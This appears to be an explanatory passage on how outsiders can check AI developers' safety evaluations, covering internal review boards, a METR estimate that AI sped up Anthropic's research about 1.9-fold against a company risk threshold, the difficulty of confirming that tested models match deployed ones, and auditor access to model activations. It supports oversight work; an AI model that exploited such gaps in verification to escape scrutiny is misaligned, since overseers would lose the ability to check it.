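Companies do much of the testing internally, according to Kumari's November 2026 Business Standard report, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI's process, for example, can include review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These bodies can challenge a conclusion, but they belong to the organisation whose model is under review.

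An outside evaluator's estimate can give readers grounds to dispute a developer's conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. thezvi argues that this estimate undermines Anthropic's confidence that its model had not crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds. The estimate concerned the speed of research, so it does not confirm any claim about what the model represents internally.

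Outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's published tests. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, explains that even if the evaluators' software is open to everyone, nobody outside can confirm that the developer tested the same system the public uses, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang compares this with proprietary operating systems, for which the norm is now to make builds reproducible and give each component a hash, a short code that changes if the component does.

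Even if two models are confirmed to be identical, an outsider can't repeat an ablation or train a new probe without access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't normally have. A developer could give selected auditors this access without publishing the model. The auditors could then choose their own prompts and null models.

It is unclear whether any regulator or standards body requires developers to confirm findings about internals in a particular way. Kumari reports that technology companies have called for independent assessments and for more government oversight to establish common safety standards. This suggests that developers had not agreed on common standards for safety testing in general by November 2026, although individual regulators may have their own requirements.
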